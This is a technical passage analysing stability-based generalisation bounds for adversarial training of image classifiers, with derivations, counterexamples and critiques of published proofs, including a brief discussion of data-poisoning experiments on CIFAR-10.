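Farnia and Ozdaglar found the opposite pattern in GANs. Training and test losses stayed close with one maximisation step per minimisation step, but with 100 steps a considerable gap opened after 30,000 iterations. Xing and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to differences between the two problems. The maximiser in a GAN is a network that learns throughout training, while an adversarial attack is computed afresh for each image.

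### The same bound for every budget

Neither α√T nor αT/n contains the perturbation budget ε, so ε can affect the bound only through L, which has to hold for perturbed inputs as well as clean ones. For one pass with α = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 in clean training and jumps to 9.0 as soon as ε is above zero, even if the attacker can change each pixel by only a millionth of a grey level. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the measured gap grew with ε.

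A tiny budget is harmless in the regression example too. With ε = 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the step that drove the two runs apart leaves them 0.0016 apart, the same as on the clean loss. The change in slope at the kink is proportional to ε, but the proof replaces it with 2L, the largest possible difference between two gradients. The lower bound does not justify this replacement for ordinary smooth losses, because its construction uses a clean loss whose slope already changes almost as abruptly as at a kink.

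## A bound that grows with the size of the attack

The non-smooth bound does not depend on ε because its proof allows every pair of gradients to differ by the maximum, 2L. An attacker with a small budget can change a gradient only a little, so Xiao and colleagues replace 2L with a constant proportional to ε. Their bound equals the clean one at ε = 0 and grows with ε.

### How sharp a kink can be

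Take two weight vectors u and v and one training example with input x. Let x_u be the worst input within the budget for u, and x_v the worst one for v. The gradient of the adversarial loss at u is the gradient of the clean loss at x_u, and likewise for v. Inserting the clean gradient at v and x_u between the two gives

‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(u, x_u) − ∇ℓ(v, x_u)‖ + ‖∇ℓ(v, x_u) − ∇ℓ(v, x_v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ + 2εL_z.

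The last step holds because x_u and x_v both lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. A loss that satisfies this inequality is η-approximately smooth, with η = 2εL_z. If η is zero, the loss is smooth in the ordinary sense.

In the regression example with one weight, x = y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the slope of the adversarial loss jumps by 0.40 at w = 1. At that weight, the gradient of the clean loss with respect to w changes with the input at a rate of at most 2.4, so the inequality bounds the jump by 0.48. With ε = 0.0001, the jump shrinks to 0.0004.

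The inequality is useful only if η is below 2L, since no two gradients can differ by more than that. For L = 1 and ε = 8/255, this requires L_z to be below 32. On CIFAR-10, a constant of 1 measured in the Euclidean norm can be as large as 55 in the ℓ∞ norm, which applies here. The examples below therefore use L_z = 1 for convenience, and this value may be optimistic.

### From one step to T steps

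The rest of the proof follows two training runs, as Hardt and colleagues did, for a clean loss that is convex in the weights and a step size α of at most 1/β. Only the steps on shared examples change. A clean step could not push the runs apart, but the attack changes each run's gradient by at most εL_z. It therefore moves each run by at most an extra αεL_z, and the distance grows by at most 2αεL_z = αη. Adding the 2αL/n that the replaced example contributes on average, and multiplying by L, gives

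expected robust gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) Σ α_t.

When ε = 0, this is the bound of Hardt and colleagues. The attack adds the term LηΣα_t, which does not contain n. For L = 1, n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, this term is larger than the sampling term 2L²Σα_t/n when L_z is above about 0.0006. With L_z = 1, it is about 1,600 times as large, and with steps of 0.01 the bound passes 1 after about 1,600 steps, or four epochs with batches of 128 images. The clean bound would take 2.5 million steps to reach 1.

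Xiao and colleagues prove similar bounds for other losses. In the table, μ is the minimum curvature of a strongly convex loss and B is the largest possible value of the loss.

| Loss | Step size | Bound on the expected robust gap |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | at most 1/β | L(η + 2L/n) Σ α_t |
| Strongly convex | constant, at most 1/β | Lη/μ + 2L²/(μn) |
| Not convex | at most 1/(βt) | B/(n − 1) + (2L² + Lηn)T / (β(n − 1)) |

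The strongly convex bound again does not grow with T, but it can be very large. For μ = 0.0005, the attack raises it from 0.08 to about 126.

If β = B = 1, the non-convex bound in the table passes 1 after 16 steps. It does so this early mostly because of a shortcut that makes almost no use of the waiting time before the two runs reach the example that differs. The paper's appendix gives a version with the waiting time set to minimise the bound. With the same constants, that version is 0.50 after one pass through the data and reaches 1 just before the fourth. The corresponding clean bound after one pass is 0.013.

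### Early stopping and weight averaging

A run that stops too early fits the training set badly. For convex losses, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on the optimisation error and get

excess risk ≤ LηαT + 2L²αT/n + D₀²/(αT) + L²α,

where D₀ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The optimisation part applies to the best step up to T, not necessarily the last. The first two terms grow with T and the third shrinks, so the sum is smallest at

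T* = D₀ / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)).

With D₀ = L = L_z = 1 and α = 0.01, T* is about 400 steps, or one epoch, and the excess risk is at most 0.51. Without the attack, T* is about 15,800 steps, or 40 epochs, and the excess risk is at most 0.023. Because D₀, L and L_z are unknown for a real network, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point with held-out images, as Rice and colleagues did.

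Xiao and colleagues apply the same bound to cyclic schedules, in which the step size rises linearly from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. If the peak is 2α, the step sizes over T steps have the same sum as T constant steps of size α, so the bound is the same. Because cyclic schedules usually need fewer steps, they regard them as another form of early stopping.

With constant steps, averaging the weights over the whole run halves the generalisation bound and leaves the optimisation bound unchanged. The generalisation bound halves because early steps affect almost every weight vector in the average and late steps affect only a few, so a step affects half of them on average. The reduction is smaller if the largest steps come first. On Rice and colleagues' schedule, where α falls from 0.1 to 0.001, averaging from the start would reduce the bound to 73% of its original value.

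### The gap between √T and T

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some convex, η-approximately smooth losses and some pair of neighbouring training sets, the expected distance between the two runs is at least of order

ηα√T + LαT/n.

The construction follows Bassily and colleagues but multiplies the loss on the shared example by η. It works only if the model has at least as many weights as there are training steps. The attack term grows as √T in this lower bound but as T in the upper bound, and the paper does not resolve this difference.

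The proof of the linear rate doesn't use the fact that the attacker picks the worst input. Its limit of αη for shared examples holds for any rule that moves the image by at most ε, including random noise, and some of these rules do produce linear growth. Suppose the clean loss is θx, with a single weight θ and a clean input of zero, and the perturbation makes the loss as small as possible. A run with a positive weight then gets the input −ε, which increases its weight, while a run with a negative weight gets +ε, which decreases its weight. The two weights move apart by 2αε at every step, which is exactly αη. A worst-case attack reverses the signs of both inputs, which moves the weights towards zero.

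For exact worst-case attacks on convex losses, another inequality in the paper gives the smaller rate. Let g be the difference between the two runs' adversarial gradients on a shared example. Xiao and colleagues show that ⟨g, u − v⟩ is at least (‖g‖ − η)²/β whenever ‖g‖ exceeds η. They use this to derive linear growth, but it can go straight into the squared distance after a step, as in the proof by Bassily and colleagues:

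‖u − v‖² − 2α⟨g, u − v⟩ + α²‖g‖².

For α ≤ 1/β, the last two terms add up to at most α²(‖g‖² − 2(‖g‖ − η)²). This is largest at ‖g‖ = 2η, where it equals 2α²η². If ‖g‖ is below η, convexity alone keeps the increase below α²η². So a shared step adds at most 2α²η² to the squared distance, and T such steps produce a distance of at most √2·ηα√T. Including the steps on the replaced example,

E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ √2·ηα√T + 2LαT/n.

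This matches the lower bound apart from constants, so it settles the rate for convex approximately smooth losses. Published bounds have not used this result. The later convex bound of Wang and colleagues, for example, still contains the term LηαT.

The table compares the four convex bounds on the gap for n = 50,000, L = L_z = 1 and ε = 8/255. The second row is again only an illustration.

| Training | Clean loss | Kinks, ignoring ε | Xiao and colleagues | With √T |
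|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, single-example steps, α = 0.01 | 0.02 | 9.0 | 31 | 0.22 |
| Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch schedule | 0.17 | 80 | 259 | 1.9 |
| n² steps, α = n^(−3/2) | 0.0089 | 0.036 | 14 | 0.0093 |

After about 4,000 steps of any constant size, the linear bound is larger than the bound that ignores ε. The √T bound is smaller than both in every row, and on the last schedule the attack adds almost nothing to it. With the √T bound, the best stopping time in the earlier example rises from 400 to about 3,600 steps, and the limit on the excess risk falls from 0.51 to 0.09.

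These improvements depend on L_z, and at L_z = 32 the √T bound is about as large as the bound that ignores ε. They also require the loss to be convex. Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the existing distance by up to 1 + αβ, and ⟨g, u − v⟩ can be negative, so the argument fails for neural networks.

### What happens with more data

In both versions, the attack term stays the same as n grows. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the bound suggests robust test error rises with T even with infinitely many training examples. But this term comes from the proof, and the generalisation gap itself disappears as n goes to infinity.

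For a fixed number of steps, this follows from the waiting time. With batches of b images, the probability that two runs sample the replaced example within T steps is at most bT/n. If the loss lies between 0 and B, the expected gap is at most B·bT/n, whatever the attack. The linear bound reaches 1 after 1,600 steps, which use about 200,000 images. With 50 million training images, the expected gap after these steps would be at most 0.004B, while the linear bound would still be about 1.

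If T grows with n, a covering argument gives the same limit, provided the network has a fixed number of weights N and the weights stay within a ball of radius R.

1. Choose a finite set of weight vectors such that every point in the ball lies within distance r of one of them. For r ≤ R, (3R/r)^N vectors are enough.
2. For each chosen vector, the average adversarial loss on n independent examples is close to the average on new data. Adding up the probabilities of failure shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, all of them have a gap of at most B√((N ln(3R/r) + ln(1/p)) / 2n).
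3. The adversarial loss has the same Lipschitz constant L in the weights as the clean loss, so moving from a chosen vector to any weights within distance r changes each average by at most Lr, and the gap by at most 2Lr.

Every weight vector in the ball then has a robust gap of at most

2Lr + B√((N ln(3R/r) + ln(1/p)) / 2n).

With r = R/n, this goes to zero as n grows, for any ε and any number of training steps. A network trained for 200 epochs on enough images would have almost no robust generalisation gap. Its robust test error could be high only if its robust training error were high too.

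The argument is of little use with 50,000 images. For a network with 6 million weights and 3R/r = 1,000, the square root is about 20, and lowering it to 0.1 would require about two billion images. Bassily and colleagues point out that for general convex problems, any bound that covers all weights at once must grow at least as fast as √(N/n). Stability bounds avoid this dependence on N, so they remain attractive for large networks.

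Experiments also fit poorly with the idea that more data cannot reduce part of the gap. Going from 50,000 to 50 million images lowers the linear bound by less than 0.1% at a fixed number of steps, but generated images have helped lower the robust test error of CIFAR-10 networks by more than ten percentage points.

### Whether the bound explains robust overfitting

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attack term may explain robust overfitting. Once LηαT outweighs the other terms, the bound on the excess risk rises with further training. They say their results suggest that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT.

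Neither theorem implies such a fall. The upper bound limits how large the gap can be, and a gap of zero would satisfy it at every T. The lower bound is on the distance between the two final weight vectors, for losses built to make that distance large. In that construction, all the training examples are identical except the replaced one, and both weight vectors have almost zero loss on the repeated example. The weights end up far apart, but the loss on typical data does not change noticeably. The constructed loss is also only approximately smooth, and the paper does not derive it from a clean loss and an attacker, whereas Xing and colleagues did so for their lower bound.

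By the same reasoning, clean training should overfit too. In the example above, the clean excess-risk bound is lowest at 40 epochs and rises afterwards, but networks usually keep improving on clean images long after they fit the training set.

The bound also grows at the wrong time. On Rice and colleagues' schedule, 95% of the sum of the step sizes comes from the first 100 epochs, so almost all of the bound's growth occurs while robust test error is still falling. Robust overfitting starts right after the step size drops by a factor of ten, which makes the bound grow ten times more slowly.

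Xiao and colleagues removed this complication by using a constant step size. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with α = 0.01 and attack budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10/255. Robust training accuracy kept rising while robust test accuracy eventually fell, and the fall was faster with a larger budget. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without a sudden cut in the step size, and it worsens as ε grows, as the bound suggests. But as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a larger ε makes both the training and the test problem harder. The paper also reports no error bars and no measurements of L_z or of the distance between runs, so the experiments cannot show that instability caused the decline.

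Xiao and colleagues describe the decline as close to linear in T for ε = 2/255 and closer to √T for larger budgets, and leave the reason as an open question. The √T bound may explain the difference, because its sampling term is linear in T and matters most when ε is small, while its attack term grows as √T and dominates when ε is large. With ε = 2/255 and L = L_z = 1, however, the sampling term would take almost 800 epochs to overtake the attack term. A smaller L_z would make this happen sooner, but checking the explanation requires measuring the constants. The explanation would also have to carry over from convex losses to networks.

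### Extensions from 2025

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the convex bound to K computers that each hold n examples. After every training step, each computer averages its weights with those of its neighbours in a network. The expected gap is at most

2L(εL_z + L/(Kn)) Σ α_t.

This is Xiao and colleagues' bound with Kn examples instead of n. Cooperation reduces the sampling term but not the attack term, which is still linear in T.

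Hosseini and colleagues tested the prediction with logistic regression on artificial data, using ten computers with ten examples each, 200 input dimensions and an ℓ2 attack. Over 15 trials, the average gap grew with both ε and T. The gap was smaller when all the computers were connected than when they worked alone. The bound is the same for every network, so it does not reflect this difference. The experiment is also a weak test of the proposed mechanism. This adversarial loss has a kink only where all the weights are zero, so the gap probably grew with ε for some other reason.

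*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, adapts the non-convex bound to cross-entropy loss. It expresses η using constants of the network's outputs, as 4ε times an input constant plus twice the Lipschitz constant in the weights. The second term remains when ε is zero, so this version does not reduce to the bound for clean training.

The benchmark also provides measured gaps to compare with the theory. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

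| Training method | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 94.9% |
| PGD | 74.5% | 49.5% | 25.0 points | 83.8% |
| TRADES | 69.3% | 53.2% | 16.1 points | 83.3% |
| ALP | 62.5% | 54.1% | 8.4 points | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps of TRADES and ALP to their penalties, which they say make the adversarial loss smoother. In their theorem for this kind of penalty, the penalty increases the Lipschitz constant in the bound, and it lowers η only if the network's outputs on clean and attacked images are already close enough. Without values for these constants, the theorem is compatible with a larger or a smaller gap. ALP's gap is smaller than PGD's mostly because its robust accuracy on the training images is 12 points lower. Its robust accuracy on the test images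 is less than five points higher.

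## A bound that depends on the data distribution

None of the stability bounds so far depends on the data distribution D. Wang and colleagues replace uniform stability with on-average stability, which averages over data drawn from D. Their bounds for adversarial training do depend on D, but D hardly affects the part that comes from the attack.

### Averaging over the data

Let S be a training set drawn from D, z another example from D, and S⁽ⁱ⁾ the set S with its i-th example replaced by z. An algorithm A is on-average stable with constant s if

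E[h(A(S), z) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)] ≤ s for every position i.

The average is over S, z and the randomness of A. By the replacement identity, the expected gap is the average of these differences over all positions, so it is at most s. If the algorithm visits the examples in random order, every position gives the same difference and the smallest valid s equals the expected gap. Any slack in the bound then comes from how a proof estimates s.

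The notion comes from *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010), which examines which learning problems can be solved. It shows that minimising the training loss fails on some problems that another method can solve. It also proves that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable method comes close to minimising the training loss as the amount of data grows.

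There is also a notion in between. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, set the three side by side:

| Notion | Training set | Replacement and test example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | worst case | worst case |
| Data-dependent uniform stability | average over D | worst case |
| On-average stability | average over D | average over D |

### Ordinary training

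Kuzborskij and Lampert applied on-average stability to ordinary SGD in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their version of SGD makes at most one pass through the training set, in random order.

Hardt and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which both gradients have the largest possible length L, so the step on the replaced example can separate two runs by 2αL. Kuzborskij and Lampert instead use the expected length, which they split into the length of the average gradient over D and the typical distance σ between a single example's gradient and that average. The average gradient cannot stay large for long, because each step along it lowers the expected loss on new data. That loss can fall by at most the initial excess risk r, which is its value at the starting weights minus its lowest possible value.

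This argument holds only if SGD makes one pass over the data. An example that SGD has not yet visited is independent of the current weights, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the average gradient. On a second visit, the weights already depend on the example.

For convex losses and step sizes c/√t, the resulting bound on the gap is of order

(√(cr)·T^(1/4) + cσ√T) / n,

compared with √T/n from uniform stability. If r and σ are both zero, SGD has nothing to learn and is perfectly stable.

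The two quantities, r and σ, don't always increase with the generalisation gap. If training starts from a network that gives ten classes equal probability, r is zero for random labels, because no network can predict them better. For real labels, r can be as large as 2.3. Since random labels produce the larger gap, the bound should be larger for them, but only σ can make it so.

For non-convex losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes c/t, the bound is

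((1 + 1/(cγ))/n) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (RT)^(cγ/(1+cγ)).

Here R is the expected loss on new data after training. The curvature term γ is at most β, and it is smaller when r, σ and the curvature of the loss around the starting weights are all small. The proof also assumes that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights) changes gradually as the weights move.

Kuzborskij and Lampert evaluated this bound on MNIST for a convolutional network with 18,000 weights. The bound was roughly ten times lower than the uniform bound, and lower still when training started from pre-trained weights. But they used c = 0.001 and estimated β as 1,692. With that β and 1,000 training steps, their theorem requires c to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about two million times smaller than the value they used. They also estimated L and β from the largest values seen during training, which may be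 below the true maxima. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker cite the work as an example of numerical approximations that weaken a bound's guarantee.

### The convex bound under attack

Wang and colleagues carry this analysis over to adversarial training. They make the same assumptions about the clean loss as Xiao and colleagues, so the adversarial loss is η-approximately smooth with η = 2εL_z. Four quantities in their bounds depend on the data, all defined with the adversarial loss h:

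| Quantity | Meaning | Loss it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| σ | typical distance of one example's gradient from the average gradient over D | convex and non-convex |
| r | loss on new data at the starting weights, minus the lowest possible | convex and non-convex |
| Initial curvature | average size of the Hessian at the starting weights | non-convex |
| R | expected loss on new data after training | non-convex |

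For a convex adversarial loss, one pass and step sizes of at most 1/β, the expected robust gap is at most

LηΣα_t + (2σL/n)Σα_t + (4L/n)·√(Σα_t)·√(r + (βσ²/2)Σα_t² + ηLΣα_t).

The first term is Xiao and colleagues' attack term, unchanged. The other two terms come from the replaced example, and only these two contain σ and r.

The table gives the bound for one pass with n = 50,000, α = 0.01 and L = β = L_z = r = 1. Since σ cannot exceed L, the column σ = 1 is the worst case.

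| Attack budget | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0 | Uniform stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.0038 | 0.0018 | 0.020 |
| 8/255 | 31.40 | 31.38 | 31.38 | 31.39 |

In clean training, a favourable distribution lowers the bound by a factor of up to 13. Under attack, it changes the bound by less than 0.1%. In both cases, the bound is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. The new bound can also be slightly larger than the uniform one, as the first column shows. Wang and colleagues describe the new bound as no worse, which is true up to constant factors.

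The attack term does not depend on the distribution because L_z is a worst case over all images and weights. One could replace 2εL_z in the proof with the average difference, over images from D, that the two runs' attacks make to the weight gradient on a shared image. The bound would then depend on how sensitive the network is on typical images. Wang and colleagues do not do this.

The attack term is also larger than it needs to be. In a single pass, the two runs are identical until they reach the replaced example, and only the steps after that can push them apart. On average this halves the term. If the attack is exact and the clean loss is convex, the √T argument from the previous section reduces it much further. When the replaced example comes at step t, the remaining T − t shared steps add at most √2·ηα√(T − t) to the distance. Averaged over a full pass, √(T − t) is about ⅔√T, so the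 attack term becomes

(2√2/3)·Lηα√T.

For the numbers in the table, that is 0.13 instead of 31.4. The terms with σ and r add 0.010 to 0.031, so the data would then have a visible but still minor effect.

### The non-convex bound and the number of examples

For a non-convex adversarial loss with step sizes c/t, the theorem of Wang and colleagues bounds the expected gap in one pass by

((1 + 1/(cγ))/n) · (2cL² + ncηL)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (RT)^(cγ/(1+cγ)).

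They set T ≈ n and conclude that the bound falls as n^(−1/(1+cγ)), or as 1/n if the adversarial loss on the training set is negligible. This is correct only without an attack. For η = 0, the powers of n are −1 from the first factor and cγ/(1+cγ) from the last, which add up to −1/(1+cγ). For η > 0, the middle factor contains ncηL and contributes a further 1/(1+cγ), so the powers cancel:

−1 + 1/(1+cγ) + cγ/(1+cγ) = 0.

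With c and γ fixed, the bound therefore tends to the constant

(1 + 1/(cγ)) · (cηL)^(1/(1+cγ)) · R^(cγ/(1+cγ)).

The faster rate for a negligible training loss also fails, because R then equals the gap, and solving the inequality for R again gives a bound that does not shrink with n. Tian and Mao also note that the bounds of Xiao and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues do not vanish as the sample grows.

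The theorem also requires c to be at most 1/(8(β ln T)²) and sets two weaker limits on it. For β = 1 and T = 50,000, this means c ≤ 0.00107. If the other constants are also 1, the adversarial bound with the largest permitted c is about 0.06 and the clean bound is about 0.00004. With 50 million examples and 50 million steps, the clean bound falls to 0.00000004, while the adversarial bound stays at about 0.06.

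This run barely trains the network, so a bound of 0.06 is less impressive than it would be for a trained one. The step sizes over the whole pass add up to 0.012, whereas the step size for a single update in Rice and colleagues' schedule starts at 0.1. A much simpler argument gives a better bound. The starting weights do not depend on the training set, so their expected gap is zero. Training moves them by at most L times the sum of the step sizes, and a move of length d changes the gap by at most 2Ld. The expected gap is therefore at most 2L²Σα_t, or 0.024, for any distribution.

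### What the curvature does

Wang and colleagues interpret their theorem as showing that a smaller γ gives a tighter bound, so adversarial training should start from weights where the loss is low and gently curved. In the permitted range of step sizes, their formula behaves in the opposite way if β is at least 1. There cγ is so small that the bound is close to

(ηL + 2L²/n) / γ,

and halving the curvature roughly doubles it. The clean formula of Kuzborskij and Lampert has the same defect in its own permitted range.

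The cause is a shortcut near the end of the proof. Write q for cγ, and suppose that the runs do not meet the replaced example in the first m steps. The proof has to add up how much each later step contributes to the final distance. An integral limits this sum to ((T/m)^q − 1)/q, but the proof drops the −1. For large q this hardly matters. As q goes to zero, however, the full expression approaches ln(T/m), while the shortened one grows without limit. With the −1 restored, the expected gap is at most

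cL(η + 2L/n)·((T/m)^q − 1)/q + mR/n for any m from 1 to T.

This version does get smaller as γ falls. For the numbers above and m = 1, the bound is about 0.0007 instead of 0.06. But reducing γ from 1 to zero lowers it by less than 1%, because the run is too short for curvature to drive the weights far apart.

The final loss R matters just as little in the original formula, where its exponent is about 0.001. If R falls from 1 to 0.01, the bound drops by about half a percent.

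### The second derivative of a maximum

To bring the initial curvature into the bound, Wang and colleagues assume that the Hessian of the clean loss changes by at most H_θ times the change in the weights and at most H_z times the change in the input. They state that the Hessian of the adversarial loss h then changes by at most H_θ‖u − v‖ + 2εH_z between weights u and v. The proof equates the Hessian of h at u with the Hessian of the clean loss at u and x_u, the worst input for u.

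For first derivatives, that substitution is correct. If the worst input is unique, its movement has no first-order effect on the maximum. It does affect the second derivative. When the worst input lies inside the budget and moves smoothly with the weights, the chain rule gives

∇²h = ∇²_θθ ℓ − ∇²_θx ℓ · (∇²_xx ℓ)⁻¹ · ∇²_xθ ℓ,

and the proof leaves out the second part.

An example with a single weight shows that the statement itself is false. Let the clean loss be θx − x²/20, with a clean input of zero and a budget of 0.1. At every fixed x this loss is linear in θ, so its second derivative is zero and H_θ = H_z = 0. The statement then implies that the second derivative of h is constant. But for |θ| up to 0.01, the worst input is 10θ, so h = 5θ² and its second derivative is 10. For larger |θ|, the worst input stays at the edge of the budget, so h = 0.1|θ| − 0.0005 and its second derivative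 is zero.

Kinks cause a further problem because h has no second derivative there. In the earlier regression example, one step on the same image increased the distance between two runs by a factor of 19, but the lemma that uses the Hessian allows at most 1.33.

The theorem can be repaired without second derivatives of h. Splitting the gradient difference as Xiao and colleagues do gives

‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(u, x_u) − ∇ℓ(v, x_u)‖ + η.

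The first term on the right compares clean gradients at one fixed input, so the ordinary Hessian applies. The term is at most ‖u − v‖ times the sum of the clean curvature at the starting weights, H_θ times the distance the runs have travelled, and εH_z. The proof already accounts for the constant η by adding αη at every shared step. The bound therefore keeps its form, with γ now based on the curvature of the clean loss.

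### Several passes and real networks

Robust overfitting appears after about a hundred passes, but both theorems cover only one. A third theorem by Wang and colleagues covers several passes and allows c up to 1/β, but it replaces γ with β in the non-convex formula, so the bound depends on the distribution only through R. They state the theorem for convex losses, but the proof never uses convexity.

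R affects the bound here. With cβ = 1, L = L_z = 1, n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, the bound after k passes is about 0.50·√(kR). The corresponding bound from Xiao and colleagues has the largest possible loss, B, in place of R, so the new bound is half as large as theirs when R is a quarter of B.

However, R is the adversarial loss on new data, which is the quantity a generalisation bound is meant to limit. The formula can still bound R if the training loss is known. For example, if the network fits the training set perfectly under attack, R equals the gap, so R ≤ 0.50·√(kR) and R is at most about 0.25k. For a loss between 0 and 1, this bound becomes vacuous at the fourth pass, as does the bound with B = 1.

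These theorems require smooth activations, like the earlier bounds for smooth losses. Wang and colleagues leave finding suitable conditions for ReLU networks to future work, although the ResNets in their experiments normally use ReLU.

### Poisoned training data

Wang and colleagues tested whether the distribution affects the gap by changing the distribution. In data poisoning, someone makes small changes to the training images so that a network trained on them performs badly on normal images. Such poisons often fail against adversarial training, so researchers developed "stability attacks", which are designed to stop adversarial training from producing robustness. The name is unrelated to algorithmic stability.

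The experiments use five kinds of poison:

| Poison | Change to each image |
|---|---|
| EM (error-minimising noise) | lowers the loss of a classifier trained together with the noise, so that little is left to learn |
| REM (robust error-minimising noise) | does the same, but keeps the loss low even under an attack of 2/255 |
| ADV (adversarial poisoning) | pushes an ordinary classifier towards the next class in the list |
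| HYP (hypocritical perturbation) | lowers the loss of a briefly adversarially trained classifier, which reinforces non-robust features |
| RAN (class-wise random noise) | adds one random pattern to all images of a class |

Wang and colleagues poisoned both the training and the test images of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They then trained 18-layer ResNets for 200 epochs with an adversarial budget of 4/255 and a constant step size of 0.01. The poisoning methods EM, REM and HYP narrowed the robust generalisation gap on the poisoned data. On CIFAR-100, stronger HYP poisons narrowed the gap and lowered robust test accuracy.

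The paper's explanation is that the poison adds an easily learned feature to both training and test images. The network can use this feature to get a low adversarial loss on new poisoned images, so R is small and the bound falls. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 may be unable to erase a feature of up to twice that size. Normal images lack the feature, so the network is not robust on them. This explanation requires the lower test accuracy to be on the original images, where stability attacks are meant to do harm. However, one caption refers to the poisoned data, where lower accuracy would suggest a larger R.

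The experiments confirm that the gap depends on the distribution, as random labels had already shown for clean training. They also show that a small gap on one distribution can accompany poor robustness on another. They do not test the formulas, because the paper reports no values for σ, r, R, the curvature or the Lipschitz constants. They also do not contradict the uniform bounds, which have the same value for clean and poisoned data, because the gap can shrink while an upper bound on it stays the same.

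The theorems also assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the poisoned distribution. For EM, REM, ADV and HYP, however, the model that generated the poison was trained on the training and test images together, which could make the two sets more alike and the measured gap smaller. Only RAN avoids this problem, and the paper does not list it among the poisons that shrank the gap.

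### Other uses of on-average stability

A stability measure can average over the data and still give a bound that does not depend on the data distribution. Hosseini and colleagues use an on-average version of argument stability for their network of cooperating computers, but they bound it with the worst-case constants L and L_z, so their result contains none of the four quantities. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* by design makes no assumptions about the distribution and restricts the architecture to two layers with smooth activations.

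Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker argue that formulas for the stability constants give vacuous bounds even for small networks. Instead, they compute a limit for a particular data set and training procedure. At every training step, their software computes a set containing all the weights that the run could have reached if up to k training examples had been replaced. It then uses this set to derive a guaranteed limit on the change in loss.

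A limit for one data set does not bound the expected gap, which is an average over all data sets. To bridge this difference, they also consider data sets that differ from the observed one in k examples, and multiply the stability of each by e^(−ck/√n) for a chosen constant c. If M is the largest of these products, then with probability at least 1 − p over the observed data,

expected gap ≤ M · exp(c√(ln(1/p)/2) + c²/8).

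The last factor is 3.9 for c = 1 and p = 0.05. With n = 50,000, the discount reaches 1/e only at k = 224, so the enclosure has to remain useful when hundreds of examples change at once.

In the experiments, which range from toy problems to classifiers on top of large language models, these bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other guaranteed bounds. The theorem does not require a smooth or convex loss, so in principle it also covers the adversarial loss. For that loss, the software would have to enclose both the weights and the attacker's possible inputs at every training step.

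## A bound that depends on how the attack is computed

Xiao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues derive bounds whose attack terms are the same for every attack within the budget, because their proofs allow the attacked versions of an image in two runs to lie up to 2ε apart at every step. Tian and Mao instead measure how far an attacked image moves when the weights change. Their bound falls as 1/n for attacks that respond gradually to the weights. Standard PGD does not respond gradually because it uses only the sign of each gradient component, and Tian and Mao consider this an important cause of robust overfitting.

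### One attack for training and one for evaluation

Tian and Mao treat an attack as any rule that turns an example and the current weights into an input within the budget. Let π be the training attack and J the evaluation attack. Each training step is

θ ← θ − α ∇_θ ℓ(θ, (π(x, θ), y)),

and the evaluation loss is ℓ(θ, (J(x, θ), y)). This is the clean loss if J leaves the image unchanged, and the adversarial loss h if J always finds the worst input.

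The distinction matters because real attacks are approximate. Tian and Mao trained a CIFAR-10 network against a three-step PGD attack with steps of 7/255. The network's test error under the same attack began to rise after epoch 100, much as in Rice and colleagues' ten-step runs. Three steps are unlikely to find the worst input, so a theorem about h does not directly cover this generalisation gap.

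### Expansiveness

The expansiveness of an attack is the largest ratio between the movement of the attacked input and the movement of the weights:

q_c(J) = sup ‖J(x, u) − J(x, v)‖ / ‖u − v‖,

over all examples and all weight vectors u and v more than c apart. Both distances are Euclidean. With c = 0 this is the ordinary Lipschitz constant, and an attack that does nothing has q = 0.

The threshold c keeps q finite even for attacks whose output jumps. Two inputs within the same budget are at most 2ε√d apart, where d is the number of input values, so q_c is at most 2ε√d/c. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, 2ε√d is about 3.5.

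Linear classifiers show both kinds of behaviour. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* calculates that the exact ℓ2 attack moves the input around a circle as the weight vector turns, and that q is at most ε divided by the smallest length that vector takes. With 3,072 weights of 0.01 each and ε = 0.5, this bound is about 0.9. The exact ℓ∞ attack has no finite q at c = 0, because it jumps by 2ε in a coordinate whenever that coordinate's weight changes sign.

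The strong concavity that Farnia and Ozdaglar assumed is a special case of bounded expansiveness. If the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input, the worst input moves at most L_z/μ times as far as the weights move.

### Where the factor 1/n comes from

Suppose that two training runs have weights u and v and pick the same example. Their clean gradients at the two attacked inputs differ by at most

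β‖u − v‖ + L_z‖π(x, u) − π(x, v)‖ ≤ (β + qL_z)‖u − v‖.

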